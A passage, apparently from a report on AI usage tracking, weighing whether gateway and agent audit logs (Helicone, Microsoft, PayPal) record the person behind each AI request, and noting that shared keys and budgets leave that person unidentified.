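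This evidence is only moderately strong, since some business applications serve customers directly and have no employee behind a given request. Logs built for purposes other than billing don't necessarily identify the person any better. Helicone began as a logger and accepted whatever user name the application supplied, and the fields Microsoft lists for its audit log identify the agent but not the person it was working for. A gateway or an agent can record that person only if some system has identified them and passed the name along. Personal budgets give a company one reason to build such a system, as PayPal did, but a team that shares one key and one budget can pay its bills without it.
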